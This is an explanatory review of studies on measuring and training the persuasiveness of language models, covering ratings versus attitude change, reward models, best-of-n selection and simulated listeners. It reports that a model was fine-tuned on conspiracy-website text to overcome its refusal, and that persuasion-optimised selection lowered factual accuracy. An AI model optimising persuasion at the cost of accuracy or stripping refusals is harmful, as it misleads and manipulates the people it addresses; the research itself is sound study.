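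Labels on images can also lower both ratings and persuasion. In the second of two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels reduced the credibility of AI-generated images by 0.34 standard deviations and belief in the images' implied claims by 0.25. A photograph is worthless as evidence once people know it is fake, but an argument for a carbon tax may be just as good whoever wrote it. Labels should therefore separate ratings from persuasion most clearly when the message is a written argument, but the experiments so far provide only weak evidence that they do. The experiments also don't show that ratings are a good guide to persuasion, because when a label changes neither measure, we can't tell whether the two would change together.

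### Averaging ratings with attitude change

Reviews that combine studies of AI persuasion must also decide what counts as persuasion. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found seven studies that compared models with people. These studies included 17,422 participants and provided 12 estimated effects. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.09.

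The 12 effects covered policy support, agreement with propaganda, intentions, whether people followed a persuader's advice in a quiz, and perceived effectiveness. Hölbling and colleagues tried to limit this mixing by choosing the outcome in each study closest to a real change in belief or behaviour, and using ratings only if a study had nothing better. But they used perceived effectiveness for both effects from the GPT-3 vaccine study, although that study had also measured attitudes. They tested whether the results depended on the model, the topic and whether people could talk to the persuader, but not whether they depended on the type of outcome.

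Only two of the 12 effects were based on ratings, so they probably didn't distort the average much. If both had overstated the models' advantage by 0.2 standard deviations and all 12 effects counted equally, the average would be too high by about 0.03. In the vaccine study's first comparison, GPT-3's advantage was larger when measured by unvaccinated people's attitudes than by their ratings, so using attitudes might have raised the average slightly.

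Mixing ratings with measures of attitude change would distort a review's average more if the review included more ratings. Suppose people rate AI text 0.3 standard deviations higher than human text, but it changes their attitudes by 0.1 standard deviations less. With equal numbers of ratings and attitude measures, the average would favor AI by 0.1 standard deviations. With one rating for every three attitude measures, the same effects would average to zero, and AI would seem as persuasive as people.

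Even an average based entirely on attitudes can hide large differences in persuasiveness, because a single message changes attitudes so little. If support for a policy has a standard deviation of 25 points, Hölbling and colleagues' interval for the difference between AI and human messages runs from about −1.2 to 2.3 points. If a human message raises support by 3 points, which is typical of the experiments by Bai and colleagues, an AI message could raise it by 1.8 to 5.3 points. "No significant difference" would therefore be compatible with AI being 40% less persuasive than people or over 75% more persuasive.

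## Training models to persuade: ratings or measured change as the reward

To train a language model to be more persuasive, developers need a way to score the messages it writes. Training can involve far too many messages for people to read, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. They collect messages with labels, such as people's ratings or the change in people's attitudes, and train the reward model to predict the label from the text.

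If the labels are comparisons between two messages, A and B, the usual formula turns the gap between their scores into a probability:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives about 73%. The developer trains the reward model so that these probabilities fit the comparisons as closely as possible.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, they train the persuading model so that high-scoring messages become more likely. In best-of-*n* selection, they have the model write *n* messages without changing the model itself, and show people only the highest-scoring one.

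A reward model trained on ratings predicts perceived effectiveness, so both methods will produce messages that people rate highly. Whether those messages also change more minds depends on how strongly ratings correlate with effects across messages. The dispute over health campaigns is about this same correlation.

### Choosing the best of twelve replies

Suppose a model writes 12 replies to someone who opposes a carbon tax, and the replies' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 12 replies instead of ten draft advertisements, the formula for the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring one uses 1.63 instead of 1.54:

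expected gain = *r* × 1.63 × standard deviation of the true effects

Here *r* is the correlation between the scores and the true effects. If *r* is 0.25, which corresponds to the 58% of pairs that ratings got right in O'Keefe's review, the gain is 0.41 points. If *r* is 0, there is no gain, and if it is negative, the developer would do better to pick at random.

The chosen reply scores 1.63 standard deviations above average whatever the value of *r*, so a developer who tracks only the scores would see the same large improvement whether or not the replies had become more persuasive.

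Reward models also predict ratings imperfectly. If a model's scores correlate at 0.6 with the replies' average ratings, and are related to the replies' effects on attitudes only through those ratings, the scores correlate with the effects at 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The gain falls to 0.24 points. Collecting more ratings can bring the 0.6 closer to 1, but it can't raise the 0.25 correlation between ratings and effects. One person's attitude change is a much noisier label than a rating, but that noise averages out over thousands of people, while a taste for polished writing that most raters share doesn't average out.

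Choosing from more candidates makes the problem worse. The best of 100 is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so with an *r* of 0.25 the expected gain would rise to 0.63 points, provided that the correlation among ordinary replies also holds among extreme ones, which it may not. If raters like statistics, a reward model may pick the reply with the most, even if readers stop paying attention after the third. Reinforcement learning can produce even more extreme replies, including ones that the original model would hardly ever have written.

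### Learning who rates generously

Developers usually pool labels from many people and issues, and much of the variation in those labels is unrelated to the messages. In the UNC scale's national sample of adults, for instance, most of the variation in ratings came from differences between the people giving them.

This can mislead a reward model if different people see different kinds of message. Suppose supporters of a policy rate any message in its favour 4, and opponents rate any such message 2. A campaign sends supporters invitations to a march and opponents answers to their objections. A reward model trained on these ratings would score the invitations far higher than the answers, although any one person would rate both the same.

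Pooling labels from different issues causes a similar problem. Arguments about whether to keep the penny probably change more minds than arguments about abortion, because fewer people have a settled view on the penny. A reward model can predict the pooled labels well by giving every penny argument a high score, but that doesn't help it choose among 12 replies about abortion.

The remedy is to compare messages on the same issue among randomly assigned people, and to measure their attitudes before and after the message. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, applied the same reasoning in training a model on simulated listeners. They rewarded changes in a listener's belief, because otherwise the model would earn a high reward whenever the listener was receptive from the start. They also compared several attempts at the same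 scenario, so the listener's initial belief cancelled out.

In a conversation, what people say affects the replies they get. A curious person may ask for evidence and get it, while an angry person gets apologies. If curious people are also more likely to change their minds, evidence will be correlated with attitude change even if it persuades nobody. A reward model can avoid most of this problem if its input includes the whole conversation so far. Language models choose their words partly at random, so after two nearly identical exchanges, one person may get a statistic and the other an anecdote by chance.

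### A reward model trained on attitude change

The best evidence on rewarding measured change comes from AISI's experiments on persuasive conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss a political issue with a language model for two to ten turns. Participants answered three questions about the issue on a 0–100 scale before and after. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, such as dogs or working from home.

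Hackenburg and colleagues then trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They trained it to predict, from the conversation up to each turn, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In two later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Other participants, chosen at random, got ordinary replies.

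For two of Meta's open Llama 3.1 models, which the researchers could train themselves, selection raised the average effect by about a third, adding 2.32 points to 7.3. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Small differences between replies could add up to a gain of this size. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, so if every turn contributed equally, each selection of a reply added about 0.33 points. Selecting replies by a score that correlated at 0.4 with their true effects would add that much even if those effects had a standard deviation of only half a point.

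Selection helped the commercial models much less. It changed their effect by −0.08 points in one experiment and +0.80 in the next, a difference that could be due to chance. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points on an effect of 9.8, or about 6%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more alike, which would leave the reward model less to choose from.

The experiments show that a reward model trained on attitude change can find more persuasive replies, but not whether one trained on ratings would do worse. Hackenburg and colleagues used ratings only for extra training tasks, in which the reward model predicted whether people gave a message a thumbs-up and how they rated the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. These tasks were meant to stop the model from fitting quirks of the training data, and the researchers judged the model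 by how well it predicted persuasion.

### Copying successful conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations. They discarded the conversations of the six least persuasive models. For the rest, they predicted each person's final opinion from the initial one, the issue, and characteristics such as age and party, and kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion most exceeded the prediction. This should have prevented conversations from counting as successes just because the issue was easy or the person was sympathetic. But imitation added only 0.26 points, which could be chance, and it didn't change how much the reward model helped.

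The conversations they kept may have scored well more often through luck than through persuasiveness. Suppose the conversations' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and individual opinions vary by another 15 points for unrelated reasons. The top quarter by measured change would then be only about 0.75 points more persuasive than average, so a model that copied them perfectly would gain no more than that. The reward model was trained on equally noisy labels, but it could learn from all the conversations, including the unpersuasive ones.

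### More persuasive but less accurate

Selection with the reward model also made the Llama models less accurate, reducing the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims in the conversations using a language model with web search, after comparing its verdicts with those of two professional fact-checkers.

The reward model also increased the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. Across different prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the reward model probably also picked better claims or better ways of presenting them.

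False claims don't seem to have caused the gain. In a separate test, the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but people's support was 0.73 points lower than with an ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. But in Anthropic's study, the prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments. So it is hard to say how much persuasiveness a developer would lose by filtering out falsehoods.

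Imitation barely affected persuasion but made claims more accurate by 4.89 points. The gain in accuracy may have occurred because many of the copied conversations came from GPT-4o. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 74% and 69% for the two Llama models.

A reward based only on attitude change doesn't penalize false claims that persuade. Ratings have the same weakness unless the raters check the facts, which few people do while answering a survey. With either reward, a developer who cares about accuracy has to measure it separately and lower the reward for each false claim.

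### Preference pairs made from attitude change

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, also trained a model on measured change, but found no gain from it. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that another developer had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they trained it on text from conspiracy websites until it complied. Next they trained it on the claims and arguments in Anthropic's dataset. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of texts, without a separate reward model, to make the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

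In this case, the better text was the one that changed a reader's opinion more. Each pair contained two arguments for the same claim whose before-and-after scores differed by more than 2 points on a seven-point scale.

The researchers then randomly assigned 835 Americans to one of five groups. Everyone read texts on ten issues, including whether the penny should stay in circulation, and gave their opinion before and after each. The models tailored their texts to the reader.

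| Source of the texts | Average attitude change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama after training on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model after training on arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and preference optimisation added another 0.03. The margin of error on the second figure is about 0.21, so preference optimisation could still give a useful gain. Dalmiere and colleagues note that the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two models are equally persuasive.

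The stage that improved the model did not use attitude change as a label. The model had already learned to write like a conspiracy website, and in this stage it learned to write like all of Anthropic's arguments, good and bad. The improvement is therefore not evidence for rewarding measured change, which only the last stage tested.

Noisy labels are one possible reason the last stage failed. Suppose again that readers' changes in Anthropic's data have a standard deviation of 1 point and the arguments' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3. If each score comes from a single reader, the labels will order a random pair of arguments correctly only 59% of the time. Using only pairs whose scores differ by 3 points would raise this to about 73%. A model can learn from noisy labels if there are enough of them, but Anthropic's dataset covers only 56 claims.

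There are several other plausible reasons:

- Dalmiere and colleagues point out that the pairs came from the dataset the model had already trained on, so there may have been little left to learn.
- They chose the training settings by having an LLM judge check whether sample texts were coherent, so they may have passed over settings that would have made the model more persuasive.
- In the last stage, each training step changed the model much less than in the stage before. The learning rate, which controls the size of the steps, was at most a tenth as high.
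- The experiment may have been poor at detecting persuasion. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, although older models had raised support for a smoking ban by more than 3 points in the experiments by Bai and colleagues.

### Simulated listeners

Measuring human attitude change for every training example is expensive, so many researchers use a language model to simulate the listener. Han, Liu and You (2026) trained two small models this way in *ToMAP*. The simulated listener rated its agreement with both a claim and the opposite claim from 0 to 4. Using both ratings guards against listeners that agree with everything.

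agreement = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of the opposite claim) / 8

When a listener's agreement rose, the reward was the increase divided by the largest increase possible. Moving a listener from 0.5 to 0.75 earned a reward of 0.5, while moving one from 0.75 to 1 earned the maximum of 1. The persuading model also received a list of likely objections, with a prediction of how strongly the listener held each.

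The results depended heavily on the listener. The table gives the average increase in agreement, in percentage points, for the persuader based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

| Simulated listener | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | With predicted objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

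The full method more than doubled the persuader's effect on the listener it had trained with, but made almost no difference to its effect on Microsoft's Phi-4. Reinforcement learning alone made the persuader less persuasive to Phi-4. Han and colleagues' other persuader, based on Llama 3.2, improved with all three listeners, so the gains sometimes carry over to other listeners. But gains that can disappear with a different language model could also disappear with a person.

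Han and colleagues had experts read 100 conversations and infer the simulated listener's final attitude. The experts' answers matched the listener's own 78% of the time. This shows that the listener's ratings fitted what it had said, but not that the same arguments would have persuaded a human.

Giving too much weight to a substitute for persuasion can make a model less persuasive, even in a simulation. Liu and colleagues combined a reward for the final outcome of a conversation with a reward for changes in the listener's answers to three questions during it. One question was whether the persuader was persuasive, so perceived effectiveness was part of the reward. With a moderate weight on these answers, the listener fully accepted the proposal in 52.5% of test scenarios, compared with 35.8% without them. When the researchers doubled the weight, acceptance fell to 30%, although the listener's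 answers ended up just as favourable.

Simulated listeners can also be too easily persuaded. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), models that predicted readers' final ratings in Anthropic's dataset consistently predicted an increase, however weak the argument, until the researchers told them that ratings could also fall.

Neither Han and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested whether their trained models change human attitudes. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained against one simulated listener also became more persuasive to two others, but all three listeners were language models.

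### Likes on social media

There are billions of likes, and they at least come from people. For *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Singh, Singla and colleagues collected 180 million tweets from company accounts. From these they built about 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets, mostly from the same account and no more than 45 days apart, in which one tweet had many more likes than the other. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model to rewrite the less popular tweet to resemble the more popular one.

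Pairing tweets from the same account removes many differences between one company and another, and between their followers. But nobody randomly assigned people to the tweets, so one tweet in a pair may have got more likes because Twitter showed it to more people or a celebrity shared it.

Likes are also closer to ratings than to attitude change. A devoted customer may like everything a company posts, while someone who buys a product for the first time because of a tweet may never click "like". A model trained on likes could therefore learn to please existing fans.

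Singh and colleagues used another model, trained on the same collection of tweets, to score the rewritten tweets. By this measure, their model did somewhat better than GPT-4o. They also used Anthropic's data on human opinions, but only to test how well their model could predict a reader's final opinion from the initial opinion and an argument. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the real final opinions, compared with 0.51 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-4. Predicting no change every time might also do well on this test, because a short argument tends to change people's opinions little.

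A second human test also measured how well models predicted people's reactions, using votes on AI-written captions for social media posts. These votes are themselves ratings. Singh and colleagues conclude that persuasive ability transfers from tweets to other settings. Their tests support this for predicting reactions, but they did not measure whether the tweets their model wrote changed anyone's attitudes.

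### The comparison that is missing

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a model on people's persuasiveness ratings and then measured whether its messages changed more minds. The closest is the test by Bai and colleagues in which people, rather than a reward model, chose among five AI-written messages. The result was promising but inconclusive.

Hackenburg and colleagues have already collected the data for a better test. After each conversation, participants rated how far they agreed that their conversation partner "made strong arguments". A researcher could train one reward model on those ratings and another on attitude change, using the same conversations and adjusting both labels for the issue and the participant's initial opinion. The researcher would then have both models score the same candidate replies, and randomly assign each new participant to receive the reply with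 the highest predicted rating, the one with the largest predicted attitude change, or a random one. If people's final opinions have an unexplained standard deviation of 15 points, about 3,500 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two groups.

Before recruiting participants, the researcher could check how often the two reward models choose the same reply. If they nearly always do, it hardly matters which label a developer uses, and ratings are cheaper to collect. If they often disagree, the researcher could learn more from each participant by focusing on issues where the models' choices differ most.
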